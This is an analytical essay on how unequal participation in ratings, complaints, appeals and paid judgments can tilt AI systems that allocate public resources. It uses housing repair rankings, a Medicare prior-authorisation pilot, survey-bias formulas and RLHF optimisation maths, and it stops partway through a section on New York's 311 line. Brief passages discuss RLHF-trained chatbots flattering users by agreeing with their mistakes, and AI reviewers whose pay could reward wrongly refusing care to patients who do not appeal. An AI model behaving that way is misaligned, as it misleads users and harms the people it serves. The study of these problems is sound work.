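# Unequal voice in the feedback that steers a governing AI

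## What a feedback channel is and when it can be captured

A feedback channel is any route by which people's reactions to an AI system change that system. Examples include rating buttons, complaint lines, appeals, public consultations and the judgments that AI companies pay people to make. Some people use these channels far more than others. This matters most where the system sets or applies rules that bind everyone, because a system that learns mainly from its most vocal users may come to serve them at the expense of people who said nothing. This can happen without anyone planning it, and how far it can go that way is an open question. Two older bodies of research are relevant to that question: political science on who takes part in public life, and machine learning on how to train systems with human judgments.

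### A system that ranks repairs

Suppose a council landlord has some 20,000 homes and a repair budget that will not cover all of them this winter. A model scores every home for damp risk, and the repair teams work down the list. Although the model passes no laws, its ranking determines which families spend January with a wet bedroom wall, and tenants can escape the ranking only by moving out.

This is governing in a fairly literal sense. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines governing as settling on the norms that make up an institution or community, putting them into practice and, if necessary, enforcing them. The norm here is who comes first. Lazar writes about systems that stand between people, such as social media and search engines, and sets aside the models that governments use to allocate resources, but his definition fits those models too.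 He asks of any such power what it is for, how its holders use it, and what right they have to hold it. Feedback channels bear on the last two questions because they give tenants some means of holding the landlord to account for the ranking. If only some tenants use the channels, the landlord is accountable only to them.

A *governing AI*, then, is an AI system that sets, interprets or applies rules or allocations that bind people.

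Something close to the repairs example already exists. Wolverhampton Homes manages 21,000 council homes in the English Midlands. In *How AI is helping landlords act faster on damp and mould*, its systems manager, Sam Dugmore, describes a model that scores these homes for damp. When a tenant rings to report damp, the call updates the record at once and can change the score. Housing officers can also update the record after a visit. If they add a new health problem, the household automatically moves up the priority list, according to Government Transformation's *AI enables early response to damp and mould risk at Wolverhampton Homes*. In Inside Housing's *Tackling damp and mould using AI*, a planner at another landlord, Greatwell Homes, says its tool looks at how many times a tenant has called before it suggests a next step, but she does not say that more calls mean higher priority.

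Tenants who never ring are the harder case. Dugmore reports that the Wolverhampton pilot predicted damp in high-risk homes with 98% accuracy, but with only around 70% where records were old or incomplete. Both figures come from the landlord and are based on a list of about 100 properties. If records are thin partly because some tenants rarely get in touch, the model will be least reliable for those tenants.

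Researchers at the University of Cambridge are building a tool, PRISM, partly with this problem in mind. It combines satellite images of heat loss, housing records, and "soft" data such as rent arrears and logs of tenant contacts. Housing officers would review every alert. Peter Campbell, head of housing at one of the two councils involved, says his staff do not have the resources to visit every tenant at home, so they already give priority to those with whom they have had no contact.

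### What comes closest in 2026

The stakes are higher in American health insurance. Since 1 January 2026, patients in six states on traditional Medicare, the federal scheme mainly for older people, have needed advance approval for certain procedures under a pilot called WISeR. Six private companies review the requests with AI tools. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports the government's assurance that AI does not make the final decision to refuse payment and that a licensed clinician has to recommend any refusal.

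HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other listed services by 19.5%. The comparison measures the effect of advance approval as a whole and cannot separate out the effect of the AI. One of the researchers said that they cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

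WISeR also has a feedback channel tied to the companies' pay. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) explains that their pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim, and that a company loses its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal. A wrong refusal therefore costs the company nothing unless someone contests it. A company that tuned its reviews to its revenue would grow more careful with the kinds of patient who appeal, even if it had no view about patients. This is an inference from the payment rule, not an observed pattern.

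Other governments have announced more than they have shown. Albania gave a chatbot called Diella the rank of minister and a role in public procurement in September 2025. A year later the role was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency said the project was in development, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). The prime minister has since announced a second system, Gjoni, and promises that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

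The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) within two years. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cabinet has approved the strategy. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, a technology executive in the country said the target is achievable if it covers AI-assisted handling of simple, high-volume cases. He was doubtful about fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

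None of these is a governing AI that learns directly from the people it governs. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that present AI systems often ignore democratic input or offer no way to give it. Governing AI that learns from citizens is still mostly a prospect, so the evidence on capture has to come from cases that have only one part of the arrangement. A city complaint line has public power behind it and a chatbot learns from ratings, but neither has both features.

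### The channels, and two ways they steer

In the repairs example the channels would look like this:

- ratings, when a tenant marks a visit or an automated reply as good or bad;
- complaints, when a tenant reports a fault that the ranking missed;
- appeals, when a tenant contests a decision and asks for a new one;
- consultations, when the landlord asks for views before it changes the rules;
- paid judgments, when the landlord or its supplier hires people to compare possible outputs.

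Complaints, appeals, consultations and paid judgments can each produce *participation bias*, a difference between the people who use the channel and everyone the system affects, but for different reasons. Complaints and appeals come only from people who make the effort to file them, consultations include only those who take part, and whoever pays for judgments chooses who gives them.

How feedback is used matters as much as who sent it. Engineers may add it to the data they use to retrain the model, which changes the model's internal settings without anyone weighing the individual message. Or the operators may read it and change the instructions, adjust the weight on household illness, or stop using the system. A single call in Wolverhampton changes one home's score but not the scoring rule. The rule changes only if the landlord later refits the model on those records, or if a manager reads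 the complaint log and intervenes.

Operators can notice that all forty complaints came from one street and allow for it. They can also take the easiest course and fix only what people report (*complaint-driven correction*). A retraining procedure allows for such a skew only if its designers built that in. Bachmann and colleagues list eight points in the development of an AI system at which collective input could enter, from authorising the use to adjusting behaviour after launch. Retraining on feedback mainly involves two of them, data labelling and fine-tuning, while operators who respond to pressure can act at any of the eight.

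### How training on human preferences works

Most chatbots have gone through some version of this procedure. A model that can already follow instructions produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. For the repairs system, the answers might be two ways to order the same week's jobs. Developers collect many such comparisons.

People cannot compare everything the model might ever produce, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people would pick. It gives each answer a score $r$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

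$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean people are equally likely to pick either option. If people pick A three times out of four, training pushes the gap between the two scores towards 1.1.

The next step is optimisation, in which the first model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the first model's original behaviour.

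The "three times out of four" refers to the comparisons that came in. A quarter of every group of tenants may have preferred B, or one group may have sent a quarter of the comparisons and preferred B every time. The gap is 1.1 in both cases, so the score does not show which happened. A group's *effective weight*, its share of the feedback relative to its share of the population, affects the result without anyone having chosen it.

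Lazar describes a variant in which a model makes the comparisons, guided by a written list of principles, and the rest of the process stays the same. Whoever writes the principles then has most of the human influence. But Lazar points out that the first such list for Anthropic's chatbot Claude was full of overlaps and conflicts, which left much of the interpretation to the model.

### When responsiveness becomes capture

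A system's *learned objective* is what it actually pursues after training or adjustment on feedback. *Capture* occurs when the learned objective persistently favours one group at others' expense.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. A captured system can fully meet the first standard. For example, if a landlord wants fewer complaints and the system's ranking produces fewer, the system is directly aligned, even though the tenants who never complained are worse off.

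Deliberate capture occurs if, for example, a residents' association organises 300 calls to push its own blocks up the list, and they stay there. *Unintended capture* can occur without anyone organising. Suppose the residents of one estate have flexible working hours and know the number to ring. The landlord refits its model on the year's reports, and the model then gives homes like theirs higher scores. Korinek and Balwit give a similar example involving old data instead of feedback, in which a developer removes race from the records behind a hiring tool and the tool reconstructs it from names and addresses. A landlord who deleted call counts from the damp model might likewise find that estate and repair history acted as proxies for them.

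Ordinary responsiveness can look like capture for a week. A boiler fails, forty people ring, and their block goes to the top of the list, gets a new boiler and drops back down. The callers got more than their neighbours because they needed more. Under a fixed budget, moving one block up always moves others down, so a loss to others doesn't prove capture. Priority that lasts after the fault is fixed is better evidence, but it isn't decisive, because a group might deserve lasting priority (some would add that people who speak more care more, and that this should count). Anyone who calls a tilt capture therefore has to say what an untilted system would look like.

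### Three baselines

*Equal weight per affected person* means counting everybody once. Social choice theorists, who study the mathematics of collective decisions, call the underlying condition anonymity. Bachmann and colleagues raise two doubts about it: people whom a system affects more may deserve more say, and a system that ignores everybody also satisfies the condition.

*Weight by stakes* gives people more weight the more the decision affects them, while *weight by need* gives them more weight the worse off they are without help. The two often coincide, but a tenant who runs a business from home and would lose income to three weeks of scaffolding has a large stake and no special need. Campbell's example for PRISM is about need. Two identical homes have the same crack in an outside wall. One family is out at work all day, while the neighbour is disabled and housebound, and Campbell wants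 the tool to find the neighbour.

The choice changes the conclusion. Suppose that 600 tenants live in North and 400 in South, and that 60% of all reports come from North. Suppose also that each South tenant has one and a half times as much at stake as each North tenant, and that 75 of the 100 homes with damp bad enough to threaten health are in South.

| Baseline | North's due share | Verdict on North's 60% |
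|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 60% | no distortion |
| Stakes | 50% | 10 points too much |
| Need | 25% | 35 points too much |

If the 100 worst homes instead sent most of the reports, the channel would be distorted under equal weight but working as it should under weight by need. Bachmann and colleagues describe a standard of group proportionality, under which a group with x% of the stakeholders, "appropriately weighted", should be able to influence at least x% of decisions. The dispute between equal weight and weight by need is about what "appropriately weighted" means.

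Weighting people equally requires only a head count, whereas weighting them by stakes or need requires evidence, and the easiest evidence to get is often the feedback itself. A landlord who estimates need from calls will conclude that tenants who rarely call need little. The estimate then can't reveal the capture, because it has the same bias as the feedback it is meant to check. PRISM's contact logs have this problem, but its satellite data don't.

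Some cases can be judged without choosing a baseline. If a quiet group is as large as a loud one, has as much at stake and is worse off, yet gets less, the result falls short on all three baselines. Korinek and Balwit think a complete ranking of social outcomes is out of reach and settle for a partial one, which is also enough for cases like this.

### Why some people speak more

*Voice and Equality* (1995), a large survey study by Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, gives the standard account of why people in the United States take part in politics. They do so when they have the time, money and skills, when they are interested and confident that it will make a difference, and when somebody asks them to. The skills include writing a letter and speaking at a meeting, and people practise them in jobs, churches and clubs. A tenant who writes reports for a living, for example, has had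 practice that helps in writing a complaint. Better-paid jobs offer more of this practice, so the people who hold them are better equipped to make themselves heard in public.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) adds a reason unrelated to skill. Suppose that moving a block of ten flats up the list is worth £2,000 to each household there and costs each of 20,000 other tenants £1. The total gain and the total loss are both £20,000. If a campaign takes £200 worth of somebody's time, any one of the ten households would profit by running it alone, but none of the other tenants would spend an evening to save £1. Small groups with concentrated interests therefore tend to out-organise large ones, unless the large group is already organised or can offer its members something extra for joining. Albania's losing bidders are a small group with concentrated interests, unlike the taxpayers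 who fund the contracts.

People can also have good reason to stay silent. Some voting procedures can leave a person worse off for taking part, and Bachmann and colleagues warn that an AI system might use people's stated preferences to advance a core objective that runs against their interests. A tenant behind on the rent may suspect that every call is added to their file. PRISM's design treats arrears as a sign of vulnerability, but the tenant has no particular reason to know that.

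Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) treats complaining and leaving as alternative responses to decline, and observes that leaving can weaken complaint. When lorries began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the customers who would have protested loudest were the first to switch, and the railways went on running badly. Advantaged people are therefore not always the loudest, because the resources that help a person complain also help her leave. A dissatisfied chatbot user can close the tab and never rate anything again, while a council tenant mostly has to ring the council or put up with the problem, and the neighbour who could have written the best complaint may already have moved.

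## How unequal participation changes what a system learns

Suppose a landlord with 10,000 tenants lets an AI system set the hours for repair visits. The system asks every tenant by message whether they prefer visits in the daytime (policy x) or in the evening (policy y). Nine tenths of the tenants, group A, work all day and want evening visits. The remaining tenth, group B, are at home and want daytime visits. Group A is busy and only 1% of them reply, while 15% of group B do.

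That makes 90 replies from A and 150 from B. Group B, with 10% of the tenants, therefore supplies 62.5% of the replies. If everyone in B who replies does so three times, B supplies 450 of the 540 replies, or 83%. This imbalance arises without anyone lying, organising a campaign or designing the system to favour B.

### When silence matters

Survey statisticians have a short formula for how far the people who answer can mislead. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if tenant $i$ wants daytime visits and 0 if not, and let $\rho_i$ be that tenant's response rate. A bar means an average over all tenants, including the silent ones. Each tenant contributes to the replies in proportion to $\rho_i$, so the average among those who reply is roughly $\overline{\rho Y}/\bar\rho$. Subtracting the true average gives the error:

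$$\frac{\overline{\rho Y}}{\bar\rho} - \bar Y \;=\; \frac{\overline{\rho Y} - \bar\rho\,\bar Y}{\bar\rho} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\rho, Y)}{\bar\rho}$$

The error is the covariance of response rate and opinion, divided by the mean response rate. In the example, the mean response rate is 2.4% and the covariance is 0.015 − 0.024 × 0.1 = 0.0126. Dividing gives 0.525, so the share who want daytime visits is 52.5 percentage points higher among replies than the true 10%.

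*Working with Response Probabilities* (Bethlehem, 2020) gives this formula both for surveys that some people decline and for web polls that anyone can join. It is approximate because chance affects who replies on a given day. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) makes it exact by replacing each person's response rate with a record of whether they replied. The exact version follows from algebra alone, without any theory of why people speak up, but it assumes the recorded answers are true.

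If response rate and opinion are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so is the expected error, however unequal the turnout. Suppose 10% of each group wanted daytime visits. About 9 of A's 90 replies and 15 of B's 150 would then favour daytime. That makes 24 out of 240, or 10%, which is the correct share even though B is fifteen times as likely to reply. A case for capture therefore needs evidence both that the people who complain are richer or older than their neighbours and that richer or older people want something different from the system. The same channel can be accurate on one question and badly wrong on another.

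Surveys support this to some extent. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people who failed to respond and the size of the bias. It also compares two polls with response rates of 25% and 50%, in which 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. But pollsters chose whom to approach in those two polls, whereas people who use a complaint line or a rating button select themselves, usually at far lower rates, which leaves more room for error. Bethlehem calculates that with a response rate of 60% the error cannot exceed 0.8 standard deviations of opinion. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 of 12.8 million adults filled in, the maximum was 8.6, although low turnout does not by itself cause a large error.

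### Why more replies do not help

The natural remedy is to collect more feedback. Meng shows why this disappoints by rewriting the error as a product of three terms:

$$\text{error} \;=\; \text{Corr}(R, Y)\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_Y$$

Here $R$ records who replied, $f$ is the fraction of the population that replied, and $\sigma_Y$ is how much opinions vary. Because the error depends on $f$, it stays the same when the number of replies grows in proportion to the population. A landlord with ten million tenants and the same turnout would get 240,000 replies, 62.5% of them for daytime visits, with a negligible margin of error.

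Asking one tenant at random is a poor way to measure opinion, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 30 points, but the 240 volunteers are off by more than 50.

The correlation in the example, 0.27, is large, but much smaller correlations can also make results much less accurate. Using a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

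*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared survey estimates with an official count. A survey that recruited through Facebook collected around 250,000 responses a week, but by May 2021 it overstated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. In April it was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A poll of about 1,000 people, whose organisers recruited by post and lent tablets to those without internet access, stayed within about four points of the official count.

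*Big data, big problems* (2021), by the people who ran the Facebook survey, objects that no single number sums up a survey's fitness for every purpose, and that for deciding where to send resources theirs was worth thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This is a fair point, since a landlord could reasonably distrust the replies as a measure of what tenants want and still use them to notice that trouble in one block has doubled. But comparisons need checking too. Bradley and colleagues found that in March 2021 the survey's ranking of states barely agreed with the official one (a rank correlation of 0.31), though the correlation had risen to 0.78 by May.

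### How optimisation widens a lead

An average of 62.5% is wrong, but it still leaves evening visits with 37.5%. Training on the replies can remove most of that share.

With the Bradley–Terry assumption, a reward model fitted to these replies gives daytime visits a score 0.51 higher than evening visits, because ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.51. The optimisation step then settles on a *policy*, a rule for how often to choose each option. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original behaviour (the *reference policy*), the ideal solution has a known form:

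$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. When it is high the model stays close to where it began, and when it is low the model chases the score. Starting from an even split, the trained system chooses daytime visits this often:

| $\beta$ | One reply each (B sends 62.5%) | Three replies from each B respondent (B sends 83%) |
|---|---|---|
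| 1 | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | over 99.99% |

At $\beta$ = 1, the system reproduces the split in the replies. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 multiplies the score gap by ten, and the system then chooses what a tenth of the tenants want almost every time.

Optimisation makes whichever side sends more signals a near-certain winner unless the two are close, whether that side is a majority or a vocal minority. Unequal turnout matters because it can change which side is ahead. If everyone replied, 90% of the signals would be for evenings and the system would almost always choose evenings. In the example, the sides are level when B replies at nine times A's rate, and small differences around that point have large effects. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the system chooses daytime visits 24% of the time when B's response rate is 8% and 74% of the time when it is 10%.

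The result also depends on how the model behaved before training. If it had offered daytime visits only 10% of the time, then after training it would offer them 16% of the time at $\beta$ = 1 and 95% at $\beta$ = 0.1. A sensible reference policy therefore protects group A only while $\beta$ is fairly high.

A chatbot can vary its answers from day to day, but a landlord mostly has to publish one timetable. A system that simply picks the highest-scoring option behaves like the formula with $\beta$ close to zero. Some of this amplification in a governing AI therefore comes from having to settle on one rule, and would occur even if the engineers trained the model gently.

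The closest formal treatment, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), examines a different bias, which is that chatbots trained on human preferences become more inclined to agree with users who are wrong. The paper proves that training changes the frequency of any behaviour by the covariance between that behaviour and the weight $e^{\beta r}$, taken over the original model's answers and divided by the average weight. (This $\beta$ is the inverse of the one above, so a larger value means stronger optimisation.) The result has the same form as the non-response formula, with an answer's weight in place of a person's response rate. When a feedback channel over-represents some people, optimisation then shifts the model's answers further towards what those people's feedback favours.

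They also tested the prediction on factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken belief. For each one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the best score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the mistake on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on prompts where corrections had scored higher.

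This supports the claim that a tilted score leads to tilted behaviour. It doesn't test whether unequal turnout tilts the score, because the bias that Shapira and colleagues study lies in what raters like and would be present even if everyone rated. Their theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The two-option example leaves out an exception in the theory. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average and reverse the direction of change.

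### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

When a system has only two options, whoever sends most of the feedback gets the option they prefer. Real systems choose among many options, and the result then depends on how the reward model combines comparisons from people who disagree.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data, such as the sender's group. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard preference training ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can assign any scores, and comparisons that cover every pair of options equally often. A live feedback channel will not meet the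 last condition exactly, because people mostly compare what the system shows them.

The Borda count can reject an option that a majority ranks first. Suppose the landlord also offers Saturday visits. B's tenants, who still send 62.5% of the signals, rank daytime first, evening second and Saturday last, while A's rank evening first, Saturday second and daytime last. Evening wins the Borda count, even though most of the signals rank daytime first.

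| Option | Wins against daytime | Wins against evening | Wins against Saturday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | – | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Evening | 37.5% | – | 100% | 68.8% |
| Saturday | 37.5% | 0% | – | 18.8% |

Daytime visits are the first choice in most of the signals and beat each rival head to head, but evening visits get the highest score because everybody prefers them to Saturdays. The fitted gap between evenings and daytimes is only about 0.19, but at $\beta$ = 0.1 and from an even start, it makes the system choose evenings about 87% of the time. Adding Saturdays, which nobody ranks first, therefore gives group A control of the decision again. The options that designers include can thus affect whether a group's higher turnout lets it control the outcome.

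B's tenants could make daytime win again by claiming to like evenings least. Evening's average would fall to 37.5%, Saturday's would rise to 50%, and daytime's would stay at 62.5%. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport like this. The capture would then be at least partly intended, although no one needs to organise it.

Pooling feedback also discards how much people care, because each comparison records only which answer someone preferred. A mild irritation counts as much as a serious need. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of these customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer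 students may miss information that would have helped them afford college.

The skewed customer base and the loss of intensity are separate faults. Full participation would correct the skew, but the data still wouldn't show how strongly people feel. The same paper contains a proof that no method using only comparisons can always identify the option that does the most good on average, so this second fault has no general fix within this kind of data. A system trained this way can't be relied on to give more weight to people with more at stake. According to the paper, such weighting may not be desirable anyway, because a rule that rewards strong feelings could end up serving whoever holds the most extreme ones.

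One alternative to a single pooled score is a model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop revealed a conflict that was not labeled in the data. The landlord could use the same method to discover that tenants disagree about visiting hours, but it would detect only disagreements among tenants who reply.

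*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) changes the goal instead. Its method aims to keep the trained policy at least weakly proportional to the size of each group of evaluators, and to limit what a group can gain by misreporting. In the two-option example, an exactly proportional system would choose daytime visits 62.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% under strong optimisation. Exact proportionality would remove the amplification but not the participation bias, because the proportions are those of the people who evaluate. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, departs further from pooling by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree.

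### When badly served people stop answering

So far the response rates have stayed fixed. But a tenant who keeps asking for evening visits and getting daytime ones may decide that replying is pointless. Suppose a tenth of A's remaining respondents give up after each round of retraining, while B's keep replying. After ten rounds, A sends about 31 signals instead of 90, and B's share has risen from 62.5% to 83%. B's share would have risen by about the same amount if its respondents had tripled their replies and A's had not given up.

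Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out the mathematics of this loop for services that people can leave, such as speech recognition. In their model the number of users from group $k$ in the next round is

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k) + b_k$$

where $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the group's average loss (how badly the system serves it), $\nu$ is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. Developers retrain on whoever is there to minimise average loss. A smaller group counts for less in that average, gets worse service, and shrinks further.

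One group can come to dominate a system's data even when the groups start out equal. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues gave two groups 1,000 newcomers each per round and a classifier that was about equally accurate for both. Random fluctuations left one group with slightly fewer users, and the retrained model shifted a little towards the other. After 500 rounds, the smaller group supplied almost no data. No one planned this capture, and neither group was more outspoken by temperament or had more free time.

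Whether a balance holds depends on how much a small shift in the groups' shares changes the service each gets, and on how readily people leave when service worsens. In another of the paper's examples, one group's ideal setting is −1 and the other's is 1. The system picks the average of users' ideals, and each user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. With equal numbers, it chooses 0, which is fair. If the fraction who stay is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, however, the sensitivity of service to a shift in shares is 4, and the balance can withstand at most about 3.4, so any disturbance grows until the system settles on one group's ideal. The danger is greatest where pleasing one group means displeasing the other, as with rules about who comes first under a fixed budget.

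Council tenants mostly can't leave, but they can stop replying, and to the reward model this looks the same. It is worse for them, because they continue to live under the timetable. (When several providers compete, people can also move to the system that already suits them, which adds a further loop.)

Bad service often makes people complain more, whereas the argument depends on it making them quieter. A tenant whose ceiling has just collapsed calls at once. If dissatisfaction raises the response rate, the channel could correct itself, because group A would complain more when it got poor service and so regain weight. Whether people complain more or go quiet probably depends on whether earlier complaints achieved anything. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that users drift away and do not measure how people behave under a real public system. Their work therefore shows that the loop is possible,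 but its size in public administration is unknown.

The paper's proposed remedy is *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains for the worst plausible mix of users. In practice, it gives extra weight to cases the model handles badly. Developers don't have to know who belongs to which group, but they do have to assume a minimum size for the smallest group. In a text-autocomplete task with paid online workers, the method raised satisfaction among minority users. But it can only add weight to cases in the data, and the paper acknowledges that no algorithm can protect a group that has nearly vanished from the sample.

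Ordinary fairness rules may not help. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that decisions can satisfy a common fairness criterion at every step and still make a group's under-representation worse over time. Equalising whatever drives people away keeps the groups' shares stable. If people leave because of errors, developers should equalise errors across groups, but they first have to find out why people leave.

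### Counting quiet people more heavily

The obvious fix is *reweighting*. If the landlord knows that 1% of A and 15% of B reply, he can weight each reply by the number of tenants it represents, which is 1/0.01 = 100 for A and 1/0.15 ≈ 6.67 for B. The 90 replies from A then represent 9,000 tenants and the 150 from B represent 1,000, which restores the 90/10 split. If B's respondents each reply three times, the landlord divides the weight of each of their replies by three.

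This has a cost in precision. Most of the weighted total now rests on 90 people, and one more or one fewer of them changes it noticeably. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the number of equally weighted replies that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{90\times 100^2 + 150\times 6.67^2} \approx 110$$

So 240 replies carry about as much information as 110 would. That loss may be worth accepting to remove an error of 52.5 points. The loss was larger in the US Census Bureau's pandemic survey. Its weights, together with other features of the design, made its variance 4.4 to 4.8 times that of a simple sample of the same size, according to Bradley and colleagues.

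Reweighting does not undo amplification. With the corrected replies, the reward gap is 2.2 in favour of evenings, and at $\beta$ = 0.1 the system chooses evenings practically always. It now follows the majority's preference, and B's tenants get nothing unless someone also changes the aggregation rule.

A deeper problem is that weighting corrects for differences between groups, but is reliable only if those who reply within each group resemble those who don't. Suppose half of A's tenants would be happy with daytime visits. They have no grievance, so only 0.2% of them reply, while 1.8% of the half who want evenings do. A still sends 90 replies, a response rate of 1%, but 81 of them favour evenings and only 9 favour daytime.

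| | Share wanting daytime visits |
|---|---|
| All tenants | 55% |
| Raw replies | 66% |
| Reweighted replies | 19% |

The weights are exactly right for the groups, but they have made the answer worse, because in the raw replies B's over-representation partly cancelled the silence of A's contented half. Reweighting removed the first error and left the second, multiplied by 100. The covariance formula explains the remaining error because it also applies within group A, where response and opinion are now strongly related. The landlord could not detect this error from the 240 replies, which fit the divided group A no better than a group A in which 90% want evenings and everybody is equally likely to reply.

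Michael Sverchkov of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that most methods of adjusting for nonresponse assume that whether people respond is unrelated to their answers once known traits are taken into account, and that this assumption often fails. The National Research Council gives an example close to public participation. People who do voluntary work are more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overstate how many Americans volunteer. The difference persists within demographic groups, so standard weights can't remove it. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey overstated uptake by 14 percentage points even after it was weighted for age, sex, race and education.

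Chatbot ratings have the same problem. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) treated GPT-4's scores for a public set of chatbot answers as the truth. They simulated users who were more likely to click a rating on some topics than others, and more likely to click when dissatisfied, then tried to estimate the average quality of the answers. The raw ratings were off by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how strong the bias was. Statistical models with only vague assumptions about who clicks were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of true quality and click rates fitted the data equally well. A model that started from an operator's rough knowledge of the click rates was off by 4 to 13 points.

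Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can get this knowledge from the feedback channel. That seems optimistic, because a surplus of thumbs-down may mean either that unhappy users click more or that more users are unhappy, and telling these apart is the original problem. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated the clicks, so their experiment can't show how accurate an operator's guess would be with real ones.

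Some information has to come from outside the volunteered replies. Where several people can report the same fault, duplicate reports help to estimate how often faults go unreported. The landlord could also pick 100 tenants at random and keep knocking until nearly all of them had answered. In the original example, this would put the share who want daytime visits at 10%, give or take about 6 points. The landlord could also check the weights against this sample, but not against the 240 volunteered replies, however many more arrive.

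## City complaint lines in New York and Chicago

New Yorkers can report problems such as a split branch hanging over a pavement or a cold radiator by calling 311, using an app or filling in a web form. The 311 service logs each problem and passes it to the responsible city agency. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, counted about 2.15 million of these requests in 2016. Chicago and many other American cities run similar lines.

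Agencies handle requests differently. New York's parks department looks after the street trees but does not inspect every tree reported. It puts hazards first, and it also favours problems reported earlier or by more people. An inspector then scores the risk, and the score helps decide whether a crew comes and how soon. The department therefore has public power, as a governing AI would, and complaints steer how it uses that power. But people wrote its priority rules, and the calls don't change them. A system learns from the calls only if somebody trains a model on them, as researchers have since done.

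### Few problems or few complainers

Suppose that in one season 100 branches fall in a neighbourhood called East and 150 in one called West. Each branch stays on the ground for ten days, whether or not anyone reports it. East residents report each branch an average of 0.3 times a day, and West residents 0.1 times.

About 95% of East's branches then get at least one report, compared with 63% of West's, so the city's list has 95 branches from each neighbourhood. West has 50% more branches than East, but the two look equally affected if you count branches on the list, and East looks twice as bad if you count calls, because it sent 300 and West sent 150.

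Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that no amount of counting listed problems can settle this. If problems arise at rate $\Lambda$, residents report each one at rate $\lambda$, and each lasts for a time $T$, then new problems appear on the city's list at the rate

$$\Lambda' = \Lambda\,(1 - e^{-\lambda T})$$

The city sees only $\Lambda'$, and many different pairs of $\Lambda$ and $\lambda$ produce the same value.

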